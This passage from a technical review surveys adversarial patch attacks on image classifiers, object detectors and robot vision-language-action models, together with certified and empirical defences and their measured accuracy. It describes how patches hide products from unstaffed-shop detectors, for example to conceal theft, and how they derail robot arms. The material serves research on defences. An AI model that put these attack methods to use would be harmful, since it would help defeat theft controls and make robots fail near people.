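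Clipped BagNet, a slightly earlier defence, also uses small receptive fields, but it caps each local score instead of removing a window, so a patch can still push every cell it affects up to the cap. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, Clipped BagNet had 7.1 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 26.0 per cent for PatchGuard.

PatchGuard's clean accuracy was 54.6 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of this gap comes from PatchGuard's small receptive fields.

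### Voting over strips

*Derandomised smoothing*, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, limits the patch's influence in a different way. It shows a classifier one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time and hides the rest. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 such strips, one starting at each column, and strips that run past the right edge continue from the left. Each strip produces one vote, and the method outputs the label with the most votes.

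The patch can change a strip's vote only if it overlaps that strip. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips if each strip is 19 pixels wide. Each changed vote can move from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. If "banana" has 150 votes and "toaster" has 40, the worst possible patch leaves "banana" ahead by 100 to 90.

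Wider strips make each vote more accurate but let the patch affect more votes. A strip of 19 columns shows the classifier only about 8 per cent of the picture. The original version, built on a ResNet, had 44.4 per cent clean accuracy and 14.0 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet. It was also slow, because every strip needs its own run through the network. Xiang and colleagues replaced the vote with PatchGuard's masking step, which raised certified accuracy to 15.7 per cent.

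Transformers improved both figures much more. They cope better with missing parts of an image, and they can skip the tokens of hidden squares. A strip 19 pixels wide touches two or three columns of tokens, so at most 42 of the 196 tokens need processing. In the *PatchCURE* comparison (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), Smoothed ViT had 73.2 per cent clean accuracy and 38.2 per cent certified accuracy. Two similar methods, ViP and ECViT, had certified accuracies of 40.4 and 41.7 per cent.

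Using fewer strips saves time. If a strip starts only at every eighth column, there are 28 votes and the patch can change at most seven of them, so the lead has to be more than 14. That is a slightly larger share of the votes than before, so fewer images pass.

### One round of masks detects a patch

Small fields and narrow strips both restrict how much of the image the classifier can use. An alternative defence gives it nearly the whole image and covers only enough to hide the patch. The patch's location is unknown, so the defence tries a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is.

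*Minority Reports* (McCoyd and colleagues, 2020) compares the predictions under all these masks. It returns the label if the predictions agree and raises an alert if they don't.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean photograph "banana" under every mask. An attacker adds a toaster patch, and one of the masks hides it completely. Under that mask, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier still predicts "banana". The predictions therefore cannot all be "toaster", and the defence either answers correctly or raises an alert.

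This certifies *detection* of an attack, which is a weaker guarantee than *recovery* of the right label. An attacker can cause an alert on every image, which would be a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over. Clean images can also cause alerts if a mask hides part of the image the classifier relies on.

### Two rounds recover the label

The correct answer is among Minority Reports' predictions, but the defence can't tell which one it is. A patch might make most masks yield "toaster" and a few yield "lamp", with "banana" appearing only once. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this with a second round of masking:

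1. Apply each mask on its own. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask predictions agree with that first mask's prediction, return its label. If they don't, discard it and try the next.
4. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

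The test in step 3 works because adding a second mask doesn't change the answer when the first mask already hides the patch. If the first mask has missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and change the answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the *clean* image correctly under every pair of masks. Given this, the procedure can't return a wrong label at any step. Let M be a mask that covers the patch:

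- In step 1, a unanimous wrong answer is impossible, because M alone gives the right one.
- In step 3, a wrong minority label can't pass, because adding M as the second mask restores the right answer and breaks the agreement.
- In step 4, suppose the majority is wrong. M's prediction is then in the minority, and it is right under every second mask. The procedure would already have returned it.

By default, PatchCleanser uses a 6 × 6 arrangement of masks. For a patch of 32 pixels, the masks have to be 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. A patch that begins in any of the first 33 columns fits inside the first mask, and one that begins further right fits inside a later mask. Certifying an image takes 666 predictions, 36 with one mask and 630 with two different masks. Classifying a new image usually takes far fewer, because PatchCleanser adds a second mask only when the one-mask predictions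 disagree.

PatchCleanser works with any standard classifier, so clean accuracy hardly falls. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had 83.9 per cent clean accuracy with PatchCleanser and 84.8 per cent without it. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image was 62.1 per cent, which is higher than the clean accuracy of PatchGuard or the original derandomised smoothing.

Using fewer masks makes predictions faster, but each mask has to be larger, which lowers certified accuracy. With 36 masks, a prediction took 672 milliseconds. At the fast end of the range that Xiang and colleagues tested, it took 79 milliseconds, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent. With only four masks, each would be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the image.

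Better training can help the classifier cope with the masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) takes this approach and leaves PatchCleanser's procedure unchanged.

### PatchCURE and the cost of repeated runs

PatchCleanser runs the whole network once for every masked image. PatchGuard runs it only once but limits the receptive field of every layer. PatchCURE combines the two by splitting the network at a chosen layer. The layers before the split have small receptive fields and run once. The defence then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks to the features instead of the pixels, so only the layers after the split run repeatedly.

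Xiang and colleagues keep a transformer's receptive fields small by restricting attention in the early layers to groups of neighbouring tokens. In one version, each group is a vertical band two tokens (32 pixels) wide. A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most two of the seven bands, so it cannot affect the features in the other five before the masks are applied.

If all 12 attention layers work this way, only an average and a small final classifier have to run for each mask. This version processed 190 images a second, against 192 for the undefended transformer, with a certified accuracy of 44.2 per cent. The best strip-voting method had a lower certified accuracy and processed about two images a second. Moving the split to an earlier layer makes the network slower but more accurate. When the split is as early as possible, PatchCURE is almost identical to PatchCleanser and has the same accuracy.

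The fast version is more sensitive to large patches, since its wide bands let a patch corrupt more features. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee high certified accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, an intermediate version classified 95.7 per cent of clean images correctly but certified only 33.8 per cent, perhaps because covering a small area can hide most of a digit.

### Is one round enough?

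*CertMask* tries to avoid the second round of masking. It places the masks so that every possible patch position is covered k times, usually six, and then counts the predictions. If they all agree, it returns that label. If not, it returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. The reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5 per cent for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

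This result is doubtful because the published theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that the counting rule picks the right label. Suppose six masks hide the toaster patch and yield "banana", and the attacker adjusts the patch so that one more mask also yields "banana" while all the others yield "toaster". No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "toaster". The problem is even plainer with k = 1, because an attacker could make another wrong label also appear exactly once. PatchCleanser needs its second round to handle this situation.

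If the 75.5 per cent is the share of images that the classifier gets right with each mask applied on its own, it is a certificate for detecting attacks, not for recovering the label. The similar figure of 74.3 per cent for Minority Reports is consistent with this reading.

It is also unclear whether CertMask saves computation. By its formula, the 2 per cent test with masks of 48 × 48 pixels needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs to certify an image and far more than the 36 in its first round. The CertMask paper gives no running times.

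### When the image may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser may return the right label for an attacked image, but it can't confirm that the label is safe. Its check uses the correct label, and a user who receives a photograph doesn't know that label or whether somebody has already put a patch in the image. Replacing the correct label with the classifier's own prediction doesn't solve this. If a patch has made the classifier answer "toaster", the classifier answers "banana" when a mask hides the patch, and the check fails. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this always happens.

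Voting methods can confirm that a patch hasn't changed an incoming image's label. In the strip example, if the winning label leads by more than 100 votes, removing a patch can't change the winner, so the clean original has the same label. But the label must lead by more than 200 of the 224 votes on the clean image to keep such a lead after an attack.

MRCert does the same with masks. It first checks whever every pair of masks leaves the prediction unchanged. If not, it looks for a single mask whose prediction stays the same whichever two masks are added, and returns that prediction. If there is none, it looks for a pair of masks with the same property. If that fails too, it returns the prediction for the unmasked image.

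Certifying a label requires testing with one more mask than the step that produced it. If the first check succeeded, every set of three masks must leave the prediction unchanged. If a single mask produced the label, its prediction must stay the same under any three further masks. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the relevant condition holds, every image that differs from the input by one patch gets the same label. The unknown clean original is one of those images, so the patch can't have changed the answer.

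The defence works on every patched version of a clean image only if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every set of four masks. Four masks of PatchCleanser's size could hide up to a third of the picture, so few images pass. On ImageNet, 38.7 per cent passed for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6 per cent for a 32-pixel patch. A voting method reached 30.5 and 12.1 per cent, and its accuracy on clean images was about 10 percentage points lower.

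Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with 16-pixel patches. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 44.2 per cent of them. Among the images that the undefended classifier misclassified after the attack, MRCert did so for 35.1 per cent and PatchCURE for none. The certificate covers only the effect of the patch, so if the defended model already mislabels the clean photograph, it can give the same wrong label to the patched one and certify it.

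### Results on ImageNet

In the table, certified accuracy for recovery means the defence always returns the right label. For detection, it means the defence returns the right label or raises an alert. The speeds come from the PatchCURE tests, which all ran on the same graphics processor. The table omits CertMask because its counting rule has no published proof.

| Guarantee | Defence | Patch, share of image (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Images per second |
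|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended transformer | 2 | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| Recovery | Clipped BagNet | 2 | 49.5 | 7.1 | 181.5 |
| Recovery | Derandomised smoothing | 2 | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Recovery | PatchGuard | 2 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 |
| Recovery | Smoothed ViT, fast version | 2 | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| Recovery | Smoothed ViT, most robust version | 2 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| Recovery | PatchCleanser, fast version | 2 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
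| Recovery | PatchCleanser, most robust version | 2 | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| Recovery | PatchCURE, bands in all 12 layers | 2 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| Recovery | PatchCURE, bands in 6 layers | 2 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| Recovery | MRCert | 0.5 | 81.3 | 57.8 | not reported |
| Recovery | MRCert | 2 | 81.3 | 39.5 | not reported |
| Detection | Minority Reports with a transformer | 2 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
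| Detection | PatchCURE with an alert rule | 2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 196.8 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper, which used a transformer trained on more data. In the two detection rows, clean and certified accuracy are the same because both count the clean images that the model labels correctly under every mask.

Minority Reports seems to beat PatchCleanser by 13 points of certified accuracy, but it has the easier task and its clean accuracy is 8 points lower. When it was set to raise fewer false alerts in the PatchCleanser tests, it had about 84 per cent clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy dropped to about 60 per cent. At that setting PatchCleanser is the better choice, because it offers a stronger guarantee with similar certified accuracy.

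MRCert has a lower certified accuracy than PatchCURE on clean images. For patches covering 2 per cent of the image, Zhou and colleagues measured 39.5 per cent for MRCert and 53.4 per cent for the version of PatchCURE they tested. This loss of about 14 points is the trade-off for being able to certify images that already contain a patch.

### Several labels, pixels and boxes

A *multi-label* classifier lists all the things a photograph shows. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to this task by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It can certify, for example, that a patch won't remove "bicycle" from the list, even if it can't certify "dog" in the same picture.

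A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a certificate must cover each pixel individually. Zhou and colleagues report that Yatsura and colleagues adapted derandomised smoothing to this task in 2023 and also proposed a certificate for incoming images, like the one MRCert provides. The guarantee applies to models that label whole scenes, not to the patch segmenters of the previous section, whose protection has only been tested against particular attacks.

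The first difficulty in certifying an object detector is deciding which errors the proof should rule out. A patch can hide an object, cause the detector to report one that isn't there, or shift a bounding box. A certificate against hidden objects doesn't rule out false detections, so it doesn't guarantee the detector's whole output.

### What a certificate leaves out

All these proofs depend on the limit placed on the patch. If the real patch is larger than the masks were designed for, it may not fit under any of them, and the guarantee no longer holds. A cautious defender can assume a larger patch, but this lowers certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 46.1 per cent for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5 per cent for patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image. Its clean accuracy stayed above 80 per cent in both cases, so clean accuracy is a poor indicator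 of how much protection has been lost.

Certified accuracy also depends on the patch shapes a defence must handle. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangular patch occupying up to 1 per cent of the image. For instance, a 12 × 83 pixel mask covers a 10 × 50 pixel patch. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2 per cent against square patches alone and 49.8 per cent against all such rectangles.

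Defending against two patches is harder still. The defence needs pairs of masks instead of single masks, and the certificate needs sets of four. With 36 masks, certifying an image takes 66,711 predictions instead of 666. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8 per cent against two squares each covering 1 per cent of the image, and 63.2 per cent against a single square covering 2 per cent. An optimised clothing texture that covers most of a person far exceeds all of these limits.

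The proofs cover any content inside the square, so they apply to an ordinary sticker of that size as well as an optimised one. But most of the distractors in the earlier experiments were much larger, and many were already part of the scene, so a certificate does not cover them. An image fails the test if a second object already makes the classifier choose the wrong label.

Clutter also makes certificates harder to get. In a photograph of a small dog beside a large chair, a mask 64 pixels wide may hide the dog completely. The classifier will then label the image "chair", so the image gets no certificate, even though the classifier labels it correctly without a mask. Masking therefore works best when the target is large enough to remain recognisable with two pieces missing.

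### Comparing certified and measured accuracy

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a defence's true worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound.

With a 32-pixel patch, PatchCURE's certified accuracy was 53.4 per cent in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, and it correctly labelled 62.2 per cent of the 500 images they attacked. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between those figures. The range is wider for PatchCleanser. For a 2 per cent patch, it classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly and certified 62.1 per cent. The 22 per cent it classified correctly but couldn't certify aren't necessarily vulnerable, because being right under every pair of masks guarantees safety but isn't required for it.

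Comparing one defence's certified accuracy with another's measured accuracy under attack can sometimes show which is stronger. The adaptive attack by Chiang and colleagues, which placed patches covering about 2 per cent of the image in the corners, reduced local gradient smoothing's accuracy on ImageNet to 14 per cent. PatchCleanser is guaranteed to classify at least 62.1 per cent of its test images correctly with a patch of similar size anywhere in the image. PatchCleanser is clearly more robust because its lower bound is far above the upper bound for local gradient smoothing, even though the two tests used different classifiers.

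STRAP-ViT, the token filter from the previous section, is harder to compare with PatchCleanser. It had 78.8 per cent accuracy with a patch covering about 3 per cent of the image, but under an attack that ignored the defence. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for a patch of that size is 59.0 per cent. STRAP-ViT might be more robust, or a stronger attack might reduce its accuracy to almost zero, as happened with local gradient smoothing.

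## Physical trials and deployed systems

The proofs behind certified defences assume that the attacker can set the exact value of every pixel inside a square. An attacker who prints a patch and sticks it to a sign has less control, because the printer, the light and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. But if the camera moves close enough, the patch can take up more of the image than a certified defence assumes.

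### From file to camera

A patch of width W at distance d, turned by an angle θ away from the camera, appears about

w = f · W · cos θ / d

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 20 cm patch is 200 pixels wide at 1 metre, 40 at 5 metres and 10 at 20 metres. Turning it by 60 degrees halves each figure. The fine detail disappears first, and a search on digital images may have put much of the attack's effect there. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour on a screen.

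A deployed system may combine many frames before it acts. Suppose a car records a stop sign as present once its detector finds it in any one frame. If frames were independent, a patch that hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames would hide it in all of 20 frames only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be higher, but the patch would still have to work throughout the car's approach. If the car instead required several detections in a row, an attacker would find it harder to create a false sign but easier to hide a real one.

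### Where a fixed patch works

APRICOT and REAP (a 2023 benchmark) test patches on real images. As *AdvScene* points out, each image has only one distance, angle and background, so it cannot show where the same patch would stop working. Simulators can vary the view freely, but their scenes may not match any real place.

AdvScene combines the two approaches. It builds a 3D model of a real scene from many photographs, attaches a finished patch to an object in the model, and renders the scene from new viewpoints. This gives the patch's *operational envelope*, the set of viewing conditions under which it works.

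The researchers tested the method on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They printed a patch for each object, took about 305 photographs per scene, and rendered the model from the same camera positions. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image. The table shows how often a vision transformer gave the attacker's chosen label.

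| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch (%) | Flat picture (%) | AdvScene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
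| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

The flat picture was only 6 points off overall, but it was off by 60 points for close views from the side, where the printed patch almost never worked. AdvScene's overall error was also small, at less than 1 point, but the method overestimated the patch's success by about 15 to 17 points at distances beyond 3 metres.

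The printed patch worked best at wide angles between 1 and 3 metres, but failed at the same angles closer up. Geometry alone doesn't explain this. The test used only seven objects, so one or two may dominate the results in some rows.

The researchers then rendered 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects photographed from many sides, and 28 Waymo driving scenes with traffic signs. Each scene had 2,457 views, and the patch normally covered 20 per cent of the object. For attacks meant to hide an object or cause any wrong label, they subtracted the errors that occurred without a patch, since a detector can miss a sign seen from a bad angle even without one.

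Patches worked best near the view they were designed for, and their effect weakened as the camera moved sideways, up or away. Rotating the camera about its line of sight mattered much less. Larger patches had more effect but still failed at some distances and angles. Patches optimised without random changes of position and perspective hardly worked outside their original view. Limiting patches to printable colours made little difference.

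In the driving scenes, moving the camera in one direction could weaken the attack much more than moving it in the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, were also vulnerable from different viewpoints. These results are less certain than those for the seven objects, because the physical check used a classifier at short range. Cars usually have to detect signs from well beyond 3 metres, a range at which AdvScene overestimated the attack's success. The tests also left out changes in weather and lighting, and covered camera models rather than complete driving systems with radar or lidar.

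### Shops without staff

Unstaffed shops use object detectors to identify what customers take. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, studied three kinds of attack on these detectors. A *hiding* attack stops the detector from finding a product, which could conceal a theft. A *creating* attack makes it detect a product that isn't there, which corrupts the stock records. An *altering* attack makes one product register as another, perhaps at a lower price.

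The researchers tested whether it helps an attacker to know a product's colours, which anyone can see when it is on sale. They made 63 altering patches against a YOLOv5 detector trained on snacks, one for each combination of 21 target products and three starting patterns. Patches that started from the target's colours settled after an average of 86 rounds of training, compared with 140 for those that started grey. Knowing the colours therefore sped up training but did not raise the average success rate, which was about 25 per cent either way.

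They also put printed patches on shelves under ordinary colour cameras and followed the effects over consecutive frames. Some products were much easier to attack than others, and patches could work at various sizes, angles and light levels. Attackers without access to the detector had less success.

This was a model shop with publicly available detectors, so the results may not carry over to a retailer's own system, which could include undisclosed tracking or other checks. A patch can change the label a detector gives a product but not the product's weight, so a shelf with scales could reveal the mismatch. According to Na and colleagues, Amazon replaced depth cameras and weight sensors with colour cameras in 2023 to reduce costs. That would make a shop depend more on visual evidence, which a patch can alter.

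### Patches against robot policies

A vision-language-action model's mistakes change its next input. If a patch makes the robot arm move the wrong way, the next camera image shows the arm in the wrong place, and the model has to continue from there. Most tests use LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks: *Spatial*, *Object*, *Goal* and *Long*. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, is a common target.

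Early patches for these models were optimised to change one model's actions and often failed on others. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, instead optimised a single patch to disturb the image features that related models share. They made it on an OpenVLA model and tested it on OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version that the attacker could not inspect. Average task success fell from 98.3 to 5.8 per cent, while the best earlier patches reduced it only to 41.3 per cent.

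The attack was weaker against versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained separately for each group of tasks, whose task success fell from 97.0 to 43.5 per cent. Patches made on a model trained with real-world data left task success at 40.3 and 61.5 per cent in the two tests. The paper calls this the "physical" setting, but the label appears to refer to the training data, not to trials on a robot. OpenVLA-OFT is derived from OpenVLA, so these figures show transfer between closely related models.

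In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a patch on more distant models. They argue that a robot model first has to find its own arm in the image, so their patch suppresses the real arm's features and imitates them. They made the patch from real-world images and tested it in the simulator on 12 models, four from each of three families. The table gives each family's average failure rate.

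| Added to the image | OpenVLA (%) | UniVLA (%) | CronusVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 31.9 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Picture of a robot arm | 50.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Best earlier patch | 40.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 99.8 | 73.5 | 17.8 |

Although the picture of an arm was an ordinary distractor, it nearly doubled OpenVLA's failures and did more harm than the most effective earlier patch. This supports the explanation for OpenVLA, but the picture had little effect on the other two model families.

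CronusVLA also resisted the optimised patch. It chooses its actions from several frames, which might make a misleading pattern less effective, but it differs from OpenVLA in other ways and the tests do not isolate the cause. One of the four UniVLA models failed only 17.8 per cent of the time. A patch that defeats every OpenVLA model may therefore have little effect on a different design, though one optimised against that design could be more effective.

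### Seeing only the start of a task

Some attacks assume the attacker can study a whole task in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker use only the first 10 to 40 frames of tasks that could last 220 to 520 steps. The patch then stayed the same for the rest of the task. They designed it to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm's path less smooth.

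When the new attack had 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81.0 per cent of simulated attempts on average. The failure rate was 58.9 per cent under the best of three earlier attacks, given the same frames, and 58.7 per cent under the new attack with only 10 frames. These rates include tasks that would have failed without an attack, and the OpenVLA models in Fu and colleagues' tests failed on 16 to 45 per cent of tasks with nothing added. Compressing or blurring the images barely helped, leaving the failure rate at about 80 per cent.

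The attacker still needed information from inside the model, such as its attention weights. Computing a patch also took about 50 seconds, so an attacker would probably have to watch the start of one run and attack a later one.

Wang and colleagues then printed an 18 × 18 cm patch and stood it in the workspace of a real robot arm, facing an overhead camera. The robot attempted each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it:

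- Putting a bottle into a pot succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts without the patch and 12 per cent with it.
- Moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58 to 8 per cent.

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial did not include a plain board of the same size, so the results don't show how much of the loss the optimised pattern caused. A later test of OpenVLA in simulation showed that a random patch can do enough harm to make this a real concern. The robot trial also covered only one arm, one camera and two tasks, with the patch facing the camera. AdvScene's results suggest that the patch's angle could matter a lot.

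*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack, UADA, caused average failure rates of up to 100 per cent in simulation but succeeded in only a little over 43 per cent of real trials. Simulated failure rates are therefore poor predictors of failures on a physical robot.

### Effects after the patch is gone

Removing a patch gives the model a clean image but does not return the robot arm to where it would have been without the patch. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in LIBERO with patches from the feature-disrupting attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. With the patch present throughout, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 91 to 9 per cent on the Long tasks and from 94 to 20 per cent on the Goal tasks. With a random patch of the same size, success was 80 per cent on the Long tasks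 and 95 per cent on the Goal tasks.

To measure the lasting effect, they saved the simulator's exact state at several points during an attack. They then restarted from each state without the patch and gave the model the same number of remaining steps as in an undisturbed run. Three comparisons tested simpler explanations:

- A random patch covered the same part of the image.
- Errors of the same size as those caused by the attack pushed the robot's actions in changing random directions.
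- Errors of that size pushed the actions in one constant direction.

The table shows how often the robot still completed a Long task after the disturbance ended. Time is measured from when the adversarial patch first clearly affected the robot's actions.

| Time under disturbance | Adversarial patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Changing errors (%) | Constant errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | 77.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
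| 0.4 seconds | 70.7 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds | 36.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 87.0 |

All the matched undisturbed runs succeeded. Two seconds of attack therefore did much more lasting harm than equally large errors in one direction. Success on the Goal tasks fell similarly, to 39.3 per cent. The original OpenVLA was more sensitive to any patch. When a patch was present throughout, the model's success on Long tasks fell from 54.2 per cent to 24.2 per cent with a random patch and to 0.8 per cent with an adversarial one.

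No object left the workspace in these runs, and every failure came from running out of steps. Some of the robots might have finished with more time, but the experiment did not test this. The patches were digital, pasted at a fixed position into the images from both cameras, so the finding still needs to be tested on a real robot.

### Defences and their cost

Wu and colleagues also retrained the model on states reached during attacks, teaching it to choose the right actions with the patch still in view. They switched on the retrained model at set times after the attack took effect. On Long tasks, success rose from 7.7 to 47.4 per cent with a delay of 0.4 seconds, but only to 20.5 per cent with a delay of 2 seconds. On Goal tasks, it rose from 21.4 to 88.1 per cent with the shorter delay and to 39.3 per cent with the longer one.

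Ordinary adversarial training did about as well, so the speed of the response mattered more than the method. Success on clean tasks did not fall, but the researchers measured it on only 30 runs per group of tasks. The test patches were new but came from the same attack as the training patches. The researchers also assumed that something else would detect the attack and switch on the retrained model.

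RECLAIM leaves the robot model unchanged and edits its input. It searches for areas that hold the model's attention for a long time, giving less weight to attention near the arm and gripper, whose position is known. It then tries several edits on each suspicious area, such as blurring it or filling it from the surroundings, and gives priority to edits that draw attention away from the area and make the next action more certain. It runs a full search every 20 steps and stores recent edits for reuse.

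Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA in all four task groups. The scrambled patch contained the UADA patch's pixels in random order.

| Condition | Success without defence (%) | Success with RECLAIM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| Plain grey square | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| Scrambled patch | 69.6 | 61.3 |
| UADA | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| UPA, another action-based attack | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| The feature-disrupting attack used by Wu and colleagues | 3.3 | 53.8 |
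| The attack by Lu and colleagues | 0.0 | 54.6 |

Under the UADA attack, the patch-removal defence PAD reached 40.8 per cent success. When RECLAIM searched afresh at every step instead of using its memory, success fell to 4.2 per cent. The benefit was much smaller on NORA, another robot model, where success under UADA rose from 37.1 to 40.1 per cent.

With RECLAIM, success on clean Long tasks fell from 50 to 30 per cent, although the average in the first row shows a negligible drop across all clean tasks. The fall on Long tasks could be chance, since it means 6 successes instead of 10 in 20 runs. The results with harmless patches make it more likely that RECLAIM does some harm. On Long tasks, it reduced successes from 32 to 17 in 60 runs with the grey square, and from 26 to 11 with the scrambled patch. Song and colleagues saw a similar drop when they painted ordinary clutter out of the carrot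 task.

RECLAIM also slows the robot down. The average time per step rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds, compared with 2,420 for PAD, but each full search took nearly 6 seconds. A simulation can be paused during a search, but objects in a real workspace might move. A patch that appeared just after a search could influence up to 19 steps before the next one, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that even a short delay can be harmful.

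All the patches in these tests were made in advance, and Zhu and colleagues report no attack designed against RECLAIM. The defence depends on the attention of the model it protects, so an attacker with access to that model could optimise a patch against both the model and the defence.
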